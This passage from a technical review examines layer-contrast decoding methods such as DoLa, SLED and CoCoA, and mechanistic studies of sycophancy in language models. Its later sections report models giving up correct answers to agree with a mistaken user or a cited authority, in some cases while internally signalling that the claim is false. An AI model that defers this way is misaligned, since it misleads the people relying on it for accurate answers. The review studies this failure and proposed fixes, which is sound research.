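To see whether better settings would help more, Huang and colleagues also tried 24 combinations of contrast layer, strength and scaling on Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B. They tested these on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers. They considered only settings that kept at least 97% of the right answers, and the best of these gained only two to four answers overall.

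Stronger settings did more harm than good. Subtracting half of the normalised scores taken two layers before the end left Mistral with 88.5% of its right answers and Qwen with 55.5%. In the worst case, Huang and colleagues subtracted a fifth of the raw scores of Qwen's second-to-last layer. Qwen kept only 1% of its right answers, and in the tests on errors the typical rank of the correct token fell from 7th to 4,533rd.

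Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to increasing strength, but their published examples don't isolate that cause because the layer or the scaling often changes too. With normalised scores, the same layer and strength (0.2) kept all of Qwen's right answers, so scaling can evidently matter as much as strength.

A middle layer recovered facts better. Subtracting half of layer 20's normalised scores corrected 11% of Mistral's confident errors but lost 8% of the right answers, which was too many to meet the condition.

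Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the small gains. Suppose the model never learned the fact in question, so that at the earlier layer every candidate's logit is within ε of the average. Two candidates can then differ by at most 2ε at that layer. If the false answer leads the right one by M logits at the final layer, subtracting the earlier logits with strength α leaves a lead of at least

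M − 2αε

In post-trained models, M is estimated to be at least 3.8 and 2αε about 0.3 to 0.6. With the values most favourable to DoLa, 3.8 and 0.6, the false answer still leads by 3.2 logits and is about 25 times as probable as the right one.

DoLa's filter would be a further obstacle. It discards any token less than one tenth as probable as the top token, which means any token more than 2.3 logits behind it. In the confident errors, the right answer's first token was about 10 logits behind on average. Even when it ranked between second and fifth, the median gap was about 5 logits. DoLa as Chuang and colleagues designed it would therefore usually discard the right answer before comparing any layers.

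### What carries over to misleading context

These are errors of knowledge. The prompts weren't misleading, and in many cases the model probably never learned the fact. When the context causes the error, an earlier layer may already favour the right answer, in which case the assumption in the proof fails. The low removal rates therefore don't show how layer contrast would perform against false examples or a mistaken user. But where an earlier layer does favour the right answer, subtraction should make the error worse, as in the earlier example of the false document.

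The losses are easier to generalise because Qwen3-8B gave its 117 spoiled answers to ordinary questions. A safeguard that runs on every request would cause such losses whatever errors it was meant to prevent. An operator could limit them by turning the method on only for suspicious prompts, but would then need a reliable way to detect those prompts.

The results also imply that an early exit halfway through the model would lose most of the right answers to these questions. In the first 80% of the layers, the logit lens's top token matched the model's final token less than a quarter of the time. For confident right answers, the top candidate for the first token stopped changing at layer 27 of 32 on average in Mistral 7B Instruct and at layer 35 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. For wrong answers, it stopped changing at about the same depth. These questions are harder for an early layer than a choice between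 a few permitted labels.

### Availability in the Transformers library

DoLa used to be a built-in option in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models. The library's *Generation* documentation page for version 5.11.0 no longer lists it among the standard methods. Hugging Face staff uploaded the code to a separate repository under a community account. Users can still run it by passing the repository's name to the library's `custom_generate` option and agreeing to run code from outside the library.

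In the code's comments, Hugging Face recommends contrasting with the higher layers for short answers and the lower layers for long answers that involve reasoning, and notes that DoLa does little for models with few layers. It also advises a repetition penalty of at least 1.2. The code rejects beam search and models with a separate encoder, such as T5. This advice largely follows the original paper and doesn't distinguish between model families, although the choice of model mattered more than the choice of layers or filter in Da Silva and colleagues' tests.

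The code also departs from the published formulas in two ways that could affect results on a new model. It applies the output step to earlier hidden states without rescaling them, so a layer with unusually large values can produce an extremely confident prediction. When it chooses the contrast layer, it computes both KL terms in the reverse direction, from the average to each layer's prediction. This gives more weight to tokens to which one of the two layers assigns almost no probability, so the code can choose a different layer than it would using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

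## Later forms of layer contrast

Several methods that followed DoLa also compare a model's layers but use the comparison differently. The best known is *SLED* (Self Logits Evolution Decoding). Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024) designed it to fix two weaknesses of DoLa, which relies on a single earlier layer for each token and replaces the final prediction with the contrast instead of combining the two.

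### How SLED adjusts the final scores

Training moves a model's predictions step by step towards the text it learns from. Zhang and colleagues treat the layers in a similar way, with each earlier layer's logits as a rough draft and the final layer's as an improved one. If the final layer is closer to the truth, the change between the two points roughly towards the right token. For each new token, SLED works as follows:

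1. Keep the k tokens with the highest final logits, and give all others a very low logit, such as −1000.
2. For each earlier layer and each remaining token, measure how closely the change in logits up to the final layer matches a step towards that token. The measure is a cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero and the rest squared.
3. Add up each token's matches over all the earlier layers and rescale the totals to sum to one. This gives a target probability m for each token.
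4. Move the final logits towards the target:

new logit = final logit + α · (m − p)

Here p is the token's final probability and α sets the size of the step. The formula assumes a sampling temperature of 1.

SLED can change each logit by at most α, so it can close a gap between two tokens by at most 2α. With α = 2, one of the better settings in the SLED paper, a wrong token that leads by more than 4 logits stays ahead. In the confident errors that Huang and colleagues examined, the first token of the right answer trailed by about 10 logits on average.

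### Towards the earlier layers or away from them?

The equations settle which way SLED pulls. The cosine similarity in step 2 has the same sign as

(rise in the token's logit) − (average rise)

where the rise runs from the earlier layer to the final one, and the average weights each token by its probability at the earlier layer. Only tokens that rose more than average enter the target. SLED therefore pushes away from the earlier layers, as DoLa does.

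Google's account of SLED, *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), describes the method as taking a weighted average of the distributions from all layers. In its example, Ash buys 6 toys at 10 tokens each and gets 10% off for buying four or more. A model may write "6 x 10 = 60", leaving out the discount, because "=" often follows a product. Rashtchian and Juan report that many intermediate layers predict "x" instead of "=", which leads SLED to "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54".

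The table works through this choice with invented probabilities, a single earlier layer and α = 1. It treats all other tokens as one.

| Case | Token | Earlier layer | Final layer | Target | After SLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer favours "=" | "=" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| | "x" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Earlier layer favours "x" | "=" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| | "x" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

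SLED corrects the sum when the earlier layer favoured "=" and "x" was catching up. If the earlier layer had predicted "x", SLED would have strengthened the mistake. The SLED paper includes a similar problem about overtime pay and lists a token for each of several layers. Each token is the top entry in that layer's target, which already includes the comparison with the final layer, and not the layer's own prediction. Even layer 1 has "x" there, although a first layer can rarely predict anything sensible.

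In the earlier example of a false document, the same calculation raises the odds of the false answer from 1.7 to 3.6, slightly more than DoLa does.

Zhang and colleagues checked their central assumption, that the final layer is the most accurate, on 200 true claims from FACTOR. In three Llama 2 base models, the final layer's predictions were closer to the true text than those of any earlier layer. But these were ordinary factual passages, and the assumption fails when false examples make the final layer less accurate than a middle one.

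### Where SLED's gains come from

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models. The table gives percentage scores for nine of them with ordinary decoding, DoLa and SLED, in that order.

| Model | FACTOR | TruthfulQA MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.2 / 62.5 / 67.3 | 33.2 / 32.6 / 34.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.7 / 57.1 / 70.9 | 33.7 / 29.3 / 34.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.8 / 61.9 / 77.5 | 33.7 / 26.9 / 35.1 |
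| Llama 3 8B | 64.3 / 68.0 / 68.7 | 33.8 / 33.3 / 35.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 59.5 / 61.1 / 67.2 | 38.9 / 35.9 / 42.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.7 / 77.6 / 80.8 | 35.6 / 33.3 / 37.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 74.0 / 71.5 / 76.9 | 44.8 / 38.4 / 48.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 / 36.1 / 65.6 | 31.6 / 25.2 / 32.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 71.4 / 58.3 / 74.9 | 35.1 / 32.4 / 35.9 |

Across all 14, SLED beat ordinary decoding by 2 to 9 points on FACTOR and by 0.5 to 4 points on MC1. The comparison with DoLa is less fair because Zhang and colleagues ran DoLa with every earlier layer as a candidate, although they had found that DoLa does better with a narrower range.

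A search over settings in the same paper suggests that most of the FACTOR gain doesn't come from comparing layers. On part of FACTOR, Llama 2 7B scored 52% with ordinary decoding and 68% with the best SLED setting. It scored 66.5% with α = 0.01, where no logit in the top 20 can move by more than 0.01. At the same α, the chat version rose from 64% to 72.5%, which equals its best score at any setting. With α this small, SLED does almost nothing except step 1, which uses only the final layer. Step 1 pushes tokens outside the top 20 down to about −1000, so a continuation that contains one such token loses to any continuation that contains none.

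Text that the model writes is a cleaner test, because under greedy search the filter never removes the top token. The six Llama 2 models gained between 0.1 and 1.0 points on GSM8K and between zero and 1.0 on StrategyQA, and neither gain is clearly different from no effect. The gains on TruthfulQA's written answers were large. Llama 2 7B's share of truthful answers rose from 33% to 56%, and the 70B chat model's rose from 50% to 63%. The chat model also declined to comment half as often. The contrast seems to change what models write about popular misconceptions, even if it does little for their reasoning.

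SLED is slower than its description as having "negligible" overhead suggests. With k = 20, it took 32% longer per token than greedy search on Llama 2 7B, 35% longer on the 13B model and 70% longer on the 70B model. Most of the extra time comes from reading a prediction at every layer. DoLa was nearly as slow in this test because it also had to read them all. Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED takes about 4% longer than DoLa and improves accuracy by up to 16% on newer models, including Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open models.

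SLED's settings may not carry over between models. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) updated SLED's code for newer models and searched for the best α and k for each one on GSM8K. It also gives a StrategyQA example that asks whether the comedian Josh Blue could compete in the Paralympics. With either greedy search or SLED, the model correctly wrote that the games are for athletes with disabilities but concluded that Blue could not compete, because it failed to recall or use the fact that he has a disability. This is a failure of recall and reasoning, and nothing in the question is misleading. SLED's main benchmarks also lack misleading context, so none of them tests it against context-induced errors.

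### Choosing the contrast layer by attention

Other researchers kept DoLa's subtraction but looked for a better prediction to subtract. *PruneCD* (2025) measured the entropy of the early-exit predictions that DoLa uses and found an average of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. The early predictions were nearly flat, so subtracting them does little to separate the tokens. *PruneCD* instead skips eight middle layers and runs the rest, which produces a weaker but still informative prediction to subtract.

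*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* chooses which layer to contrast with the final one based on the model's attention. It averages the attention heads in each candidate layer to get one distribution over the earlier tokens, then applies one of three rules. The rules select the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, is most spread out, or is most concentrated. The table compares two of these rules with DoLa on TruthfulQA, giving MC1 and MC2 in percent.

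| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Most different attention | Most concentrated attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.3 / 40.4 | 34.6 / 56.5 | 34.1 / 56.2 | 33.4 / 62.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.5 / 47.5 | 36.8 / 57.7 | 36.8 / 57.7 | 37.2 / 58.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.8 / 48.0 | 35.1 / 56.3 | 35.0 / 56.4 | 35.0 / 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6 / 49.1 | 35.6 / 57.4 | 35.6 / 57.5 | 35.5 / 57.4 |

Concentrated attention clearly raised MC2 for LLaMA-7B, the oldest model tested. For Mistral and Llama 3.1, the rules' scores are within 0.1 points of each other, so the choice of layer to subtract hardly matters. The study used DoLa's original evaluation protocol, which Da Silva and colleagues found gives a bonus to long answers, and this bonus could explain the similar scores.

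On FACTOR, the attention rules did about as well as DoLa for most models, and they also failed in the case where DoLa did worst. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on news text fell from 67.7% to 46.5% with DoLa, and to between 44.0% and 52.7% with the attention rules. The rules took 1.15 to 1.27 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 1.24 times for DoLa.

Both benchmarks test factual knowledge, with no misleading material in the prompt.

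### CoCoA: preferring answers that stay stable

DoLa and SLED favor tokens whose scores rise from earlier to later layers. CoCoA (Confusion and Consistency Aware decoding) instead favors tokens with stable representations. In *Listen to the Layers*, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) suppose that the representation in the middle layers stays steady when the model recalls a fact well, but keeps shifting when it invents one.

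CoCoA uses greedy search until at least one other token is 0.3 times as probable as the top token or more. It then writes a short continuation, called a span, from each of these candidates. For each span, it averages the tokens' hidden states at every layer in the middle third of the model and measures how much the average changes from one layer to the next. Another version compares each middle layer with the final one. The main variant scores a span as

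score = log p · (1 + α · D)

where p is the span's probability and D is the average disagreement, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. Because log p is negative, disagreement lowers the score, and it lowers that of improbable spans more. Suppose α is 2.5 and one span has log p = −1.0 and D = 0.4, while another has −1.1 and 0.1. They score −2.0 and about −1.4, so CoCoA picks the less probable but steadier span. The method compares hidden states directly and never subtracts an earlier layer's logits.

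The next table gives the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The CoCoA column shows results for the version that compares successive layers.

| Model | Greedy search | DoLa | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 37.8 | 44.1 | 50.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 49.9 | 48.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6 | 32.1 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.7 | 27.5 | 40.2 |
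| Qwen2.5 32B | 52.2 | 34.3 | 51.9 |

CoCoA helped Llama and Mistral but not the Qwen models. DoLa again did badly on Qwen, partly because it made the models decline to comment much more often. The 14B model declined on 55% of questions, up from 23%. Some of CoCoA's gain on Llama comes from comparing whole spans rather than from the layers. Without the disagreement term (α = 0), the share of truthful answers rose from 66% to 76%, and the term added another 4 points. The term contributed more to the combined score, which rose from 37.8 to 42.2 without it and to 50.2 with it.

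In other tests, CoCoA raised Llama's GSM8K score from 70.6% to 71.8%. It also raised the share of programming tasks that CodeLlama 7B solved from 32% to 40%, while DoLa lowered that share to 14%. CoCoA took about 1.3 times as long per token as greedy search.

Subbalakshmi and colleagues also tested CoCoA with misleading context, using NQ-Swap, whose passages contain altered answers. With CoCoA, Qwen2.5 14B's exact matches with the reference answer fell from 44.9% to 41.1%, while the share of answers that a judge model rated truthful rose from 58.6% to 59.7%. With 1,000 questions, the second change could easily be due to chance. Researchers usually count the altered answer as correct on this dataset, in which case a higher figure means the model followed the false passage more often. The results therefore don't show that CoCoA protects a model's own knowledge. DoLa lowered both figures by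 more than 11 points, but it also cut exact matches on the unaltered questions from 48.3% to 39.0%, so it seems to have made the model worse at answering in general.

### Image models: contrasting inputs

The closest studies of what contrast changes use models that answer questions about pictures. The methods tested in these studies compare two runs on different inputs, whereas DoLa, SLED and the attention rules compare layers within one run. Wang and colleagues also treat layer-wise contrast as a separate category. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts the prediction for a noisy copy of the image, and instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) subtracts the prediction under a misleading instruction. In self-introspective decoding (SID), the second run uses only the least informative parts of the image. All three should suppress objects that the model names from habit instead of from the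 picture.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether they do. They used POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and looked only at questions that the model answered with "yes". Some of these answers were right and others were hallucinations. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compute

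shift = (yes − no, ordinary image and prompt) − (yes − no, altered run)

where "yes" and "no" stand for the logits of the two answers. A useful contrast should give hallucinated answers a negative shift and leave the right ones alone.

In the image model LLaVA-1.5 7B, a simple classifier could detect from layer 8 whether the object was present, and the wrong "yes" had formed by layer 12. The shift from VCD peaked at layer 19, after the decision, and at most depths it pushed hallucinated answers further towards "yes". At the output, VCD pushed a randomly chosen hallucination away from "yes" more than it did a randomly chosen right answer 52.3% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The figures were 63.9% for ICD and 69.1% for SID, but whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 3% of the variation in their shifts. SID mostly moved all the "yes" answers in the same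 direction, pushing hallucinated ones towards "yes" by 1.61 logits on average and right ones by 3.11.

In image captioning, Bendre and colleagues traced most of the improvement to the filter for unlikely tokens that DoLa also uses. When a method samples at random, this filter brings its output closer to that of greedy search, which alone gave most of the gain. Random noise of similar size worked at least as well as the contrast. SLED's results with a tiny α fit the same pattern in a text model.

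*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more variation between methods. VCD raised a model's correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.6% of the objects that were present, but also raised its false ones from 8.1% to 10.4% of those that were absent. SID raised both rates too. AvisC, which alters the model's representation of the image, raised correct "yes" answers to 76.0% and lowered false ones to 7.0%. Contrast can therefore increase correct "yes" answers without increasing false ones, but overall accuracy doesn't show when it does, since SID scored 84.7% and AvisC 84.5%.

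Chen and colleagues directly measure whether the right answer gains more than the wrong one relative to the subtracted prediction. Their measure would also suit DoLa, which depends on the same condition. But the results don't transfer, because none of the three main methods in Bendre and colleagues' study subtracts an earlier layer. The questions in POPE are also neutral, with no false claim in the prompt.

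### Audio models: DoLa and false premises

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested DoLa itself on models that answer questions about recordings. Half of its 12,000 questions contain a premise that conflicts with the recording, such as a question about how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. A judge model counts an answer as hallucinated if the answer makes any unsupported claim, and accepts one that corrects the premise or admits uncertainty.

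The table shows the percentage of hallucinated answers to these questions, first without DoLa and then with it.

| Model | Music | Other sounds | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.8 → 57.6 | 50.6 → 54.1 | 37.2 → 38.6 |
| Kimi-Audio Instruct | 70.5 → 62.4 | 71.8 → 57.8 | 30.9 → 31.2 |
| MiMo-Audio Instruct | 87.2 → 88.5 | 84.5 → 84.2 | 63.9 → 66.8 |

On speech, DoLa raised the hallucination rate for all eight models that Soi and colleagues tested, though sometimes by very little. It helped Kimi-Audio considerably with music and other sounds, so its effect depends on the model and the kind of recording. Audio-aware decoding, which contrasts inputs by subtracting the prediction made without the recording, lowered the overall rate for all eight models. Across the whole benchmark, Kimi-Audio hallucinated in 50.5% of its answers without either method, 45.9% with DoLa and 32.8% with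 audio-aware decoding.

This is the most direct test of DoLa against a misleading question, and it gives little support for using DoLa as a general safeguard. It doesn't measure context-induced errors exactly, because Soi and colleagues didn't also ask the questions without the false premise. Some models' errors may have come from misinterpreting the clip rather than from the premise.

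## Agreeing with a mistaken user

A user's wrong opinion can mislead a model even when the prompt contains no false examples or documents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, traced this effect layer by layer. In their tests, the model never formed a strong preference for the right answer once the user had stated a wrong one. If that holds generally, exiting at an earlier layer would not recover the right answer.

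### How often models agree

Wang and colleagues tested seven models of similar size, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and the older Pythia 6.9B, on MMLU, whose questions have four options. The plain version of each prompt contained the question and an instruction to reply with one letter. The other version added a sentence at the start, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that always named a wrong option.

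On average, the models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway, so the context did not cause all of the errors. Still, a model that guessed at random would agree with the user only 25% of the time.

When the user also claimed to be a beginner or an expert, a model's agreement rate changed by at most 4.4 percentage points. Grammatical person mattered more, as the models agreed about 14 points more often with "I believe" than with "they believe". Llama, for example, agreed with a self-described beginner 48.7% of the time, but with a beginner described in the third person 23.9% of the time.

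### Scoring the options at each layer

To find where the user's answer takes over, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama and Qwen and compared the logits of the four letters. Their decision score for an option x is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

Here l_x is the option's logit, and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four options' logits. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 3 and 1, then A scores 0.25, B scores 1, C scores 0.5 and D scores 0.

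In the first ten of Llama's 32 layers, the right answer and the user's answer had similar scores whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The scores for the two prompts diverged at around layers 16 to 19, where the right answer pulled ahead unless the prompt included the opinion. In that case the user's answer pulled ahead, and it was dominant from about layer 19. Qwen showed the same shift at around layer 22. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion stops a preference for the right answer from emerging.

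The decision score is imperfect evidence for this because it doesn't measure how far apart the options' logits are. Logits of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give the same four scores as 0, 10, 20 and 30, so the score can't distinguish a strong preference from a negligible one. An average over many questions can also hide a minority in which the right answer led for a few layers.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a better measure and stricter question selection. They kept only science and medicine questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion and incorrectly with it, so every case is an error that came from the context. At each layer they computed the probabilities of the four answer letters relative to one another. All four stayed near 25% until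 layer 16, with or without the opinion. After that, the probability of the right answer rose sharply when the opinion was absent, and the probability of the user's answer rose sharply when it was present.

### The contrast with false examples

When GPT-J was given false examples, its middle layers gave better answers than its last layer, so exiting early helped. Llama had no such layer in these sycophancy tests. Exiting at layer 15 would prevent the user's opinion from determining the answer, but the model would be guessing among four letters.

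Part of this contrast may come from the answer format. In Halawi and colleagues' tests on film reviews, too, the early layers did no better than chance when the labels were letters. The model must match a letter to an option before the letter means anything, and Llama's right letter appeared only after layer 16 even when no one had stated an opinion. If the answer were written out, such as "Canberra", it might appear in earlier layers. Chen and colleagues extended their study to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with written answers, but they used it to compare attention heads, not to follow the answer through the layers.

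Results are similar for persuasive passages, again with lettered options. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) put a short argument for a wrong option before the choices. Just before layer 17 of Llama 3, the hidden states for different answers largely overlapped. A single attention head in that layer then separated them into four clusters, one for each option, by copying whichever option it attended to. When the argument worked, this head attended to the wrong option and copied it, so the model had not settled on the right letter at any earlier stage.

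### Activation patching

The logit lens shows only information that is already in the form of an answer. Activation patching can test whether other information in a hidden state affects the output. Researchers run the model on two prompts, save a hidden state from the first run, and insert it at the same layer of the second run, where the remaining layers process it as usual. If the second run's answer changes, the state that was replaced contributed to the original answer.

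Wang and colleagues patched the layer where the two prompts' predictions differed most, as measured by KL divergence. They call this the critical layer, a term Halawi and colleagues use differently. Wang and colleagues place the peak divergence in Llama at around layer 23 when describing the curve, but at layer 32 in the patching experiment. Layer 32 seems likelier, because in a later comparison of "I" and "they" in the same model, the divergence starts at about layer 24 and peaks in the final layer.

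Inserting the state from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap raised sycophancy to 47% on prompts that contained no opinion. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that late-layer states cause the behaviour.

If the patch was at layer 32, the experiment proves less than that. Llama has 32 layers, so only the output step remains, and a state taken from the plain run should produce the plain run's answer no matter where in the model the opinion took effect. The 47% fits this reading, because Llama agreed with self-described beginners and experts at almost the same rate (46% to 49%).

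The patch is also not a safeguard in itself, because it uses a state from a run without the user's opinion. A system that can do that run could return its answer directly. Early exit would be useful when no version of the prompt without the opinion is available.

Chen and colleagues patched one layer at a time, copying the last token's state from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it. They then measured how much of the original preference for the right answer came back. Recovery began at around layer 12. As a control, they used prompts without an opinion in which the right answer had swapped letters with a wrong one. In that case, patching had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on.

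The opinion therefore reaches the last token about five layers before the model selects an answer, in a form that the logit lens can't read. With false examples, the answer came first. With a user's opinion, a model that exited between layers 12 and 16 would already have been exposed to the opinion but would not yet have selected an answer.

In Llama, a small set of attention heads before layer 17 carries the user's opinion. Removing them eliminated most of the model's sycophancy and barely affected its accuracy on plain questions, although in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of hydrogen. These heads also did not behave like typical induction heads, unlike the copying heads that Halawi and colleagues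 proposed. Their position is a problem for early exit, which keeps the layers they are in.

When the user only asks "Are you sure?", the model relies on a largely different set of heads. Only four of the top ten heads were the same, and several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

### Cases where a right answer may be lost

The best evidence for early exit comes from medical questions. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) added a hint after the answer options, saying that someone with a certain level of training thought a particular wrong option was correct. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma 2 9B. A first-year medical student had far less influence.

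Joswin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the letter of the correct answer from hidden states in runs without a hint, then applied them to runs with one. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the classifiers' accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. The logit lens also showed that the hinted answer overtook the correct one at layer 28 and stayed ahead. They conclude that the late layers erase the correct answer. If so, a classifier placed just before layer 28 could recover it.

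The 5% is weaker evidence of erasure than it seems. When a model answers correctly, the right letter is also the one it is about to give, so a classifier trained on such cases may learn to detect the upcoming answer instead of the right one. Still, the high accuracy before layer 28 suggests that Gemma had the right answer available at some point. There is no similar evidence for Llama, where the hinted answer took over at layer 17, the first layer at which Chen and colleagues found any answer.

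The position of the hint may explain some of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, who put the opinion before the question. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a hint placed last cannot affect how the model processes the question and its options. Joswin and colleagues put the hint last to study how it affects an answer that is already forming. Real users write in both orders, and an early exit might help with only one of them.

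The two studies also reach different results on expertise. Joswin and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of recognised medical ranks on medical questions, whereas Wang and colleagues paired general descriptions of skill with random subjects. Following a hint that quotes a physician is also closer to deferring to an expert than to agreeing with the user.

A model can detect that a user is wrong without having the right answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that the same attention heads signal that a statement is false whether the statement is presented on its own or asserted by a user. This held in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%.

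Pandey presents this as an extension of Halawi and colleagues' result, since in both cases the model has the relevant knowledge and later overrides it. The cases differ for early exit because the logit lens can return only a ranking of tokens, and a signal that "Sydney" is wrong doesn't put "Canberra" at the top of that ranking. These heads also help the model resist the user's mistake. One of them is in layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, so exiting before that layer would skip it and could make the model more sycophantic.

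### Other proposed locations

*Belief Without Justification* (Noël, 2026), a workshop paper, traces sycophancy to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Weakening the directions this matrix amplifies most reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening them raised it by 18 points on neutral prompts. The exception was Mistral 7B, where sycophancy was spread across many directions and the edit failed.

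If a single layer is responsible for the error, early exit could avoid it only by stopping before that layer and after the right answer has formed. If DoLa's contrast layer comes just before the matrix, the difference between that layer's prediction and the final one includes the matrix's full effect, which DoLa would amplify.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, point to attention heads in the middle layers instead. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Classifiers detected sycophancy from the hidden states best at around layers 10 to 15. When the researchers shifted the outputs of selected heads away from the sycophantic direction, the share of right answers that Gemma abandoned fell from 40.7% to 34.4%, and Llama's share fell from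 51.7% to 25.0%.

Adding a system prompt with an instruction to stay truthful was much simpler than shifting the heads and worked nearly as well on Llama. Llama's accuracy after the challenge was 48.2% with the prompt, 49.3% with the shifted heads and 37.2% with neither. Shifting the heads had a clearer advantage on Gemma, where accuracy was 53.6%, against 48.1% with the prompt.

If the signal is already strong in the middle layers, exiting at a late layer would not avoid it. A safeguard also has less need to look for the right answer inside the model here, because the model already gave it in its first reply. Keeping that reply would prevent the error, but it would also prevent the model from correcting real mistakes, which it did after the challenge in 11% of Gemma's cases.

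Other evidence suggests that no single location in the model is essential to sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) identified directions in the hidden states that correspond to several kinds of sycophancy. Adding these directions to neutral runs produced most of the sycophantic behaviour, but removing them from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%, presumably because the model also encodes the same information elsewhere. Avoiding one late component might therefore have similarly little effect.

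In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training and found that sycophancy was largely in place before preference training began. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The stage at which a model learns a behaviour doesn't determine which layer produces it, but these results remove one reason to expect sycophancy to be confined to the last layers of an otherwise truthful model.

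### When the model reasons first

The layer-by-layer readings above were all taken at the point when a model gives its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks sycophancy through that reasoning. The first two columns of figures show how often a model adopted the user's wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. The last two show how often it did so when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to an authority, such as a Stanford professor.

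| Model | User, direct answer | User, reasoning first | Authority, direct answer | Authority, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning helped all of these models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became more sycophantic.

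Feng and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Llama, Qwen and Gemma. At each layer, they subtracted the logit of the sycophantic answer from the logit of the answer the model gave when the prompt contained no opinion. Before the model had written anything, the difference was close to zero in the early and middle layers. In the later layers, it moved towards the sycophantic answer if the prompt contained an opinion and towards the other answer if it didn't. The tuned lens often reveals answers at earlier layers than the logit lens does, so this result makes it less likely that the logit lens failed to detect an answer in the early and middle layers. However, the tuned lens is biased towards the final output.

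They then repeated the measurement at ten points in the written reasoning. In some cases the model leaned further towards the user's answer as the text went on. In others it switched from favouring its own answer to favouring the user's, or the reverse. Stopping the reasoning early would help when the model switches to the user's answer and do harm when it switches to its own. Early exit at every token is a different intervention, and it would probably weaken the reasoning that reduced sycophancy in most of these models.

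### What subtraction would do

No published study appears to have tested early exit, DoLa or SLED on a sycophancy benchmark, so the evidence for or against them is indirect. However, we can use their formulas to predict their effects. Suppose that at the final layer the user's wrong answer has a probability of 0.60, the right answer 0.30 and the other two options 0.05 each. The next table gives the odds of the user's answer against the right one for two hypothetical earlier layers. At the first, all four options have a probability of 0.25, as in Llama before layer 16. At the second, the right answer has a probability of 0.45 and the user's answer 0.25, as might happen in Gemma before a late hint takes effect.

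| Method | Earlier layer undecided | Earlier layer favours the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Early exit | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| DoLa | 2.0 | 3.6 |
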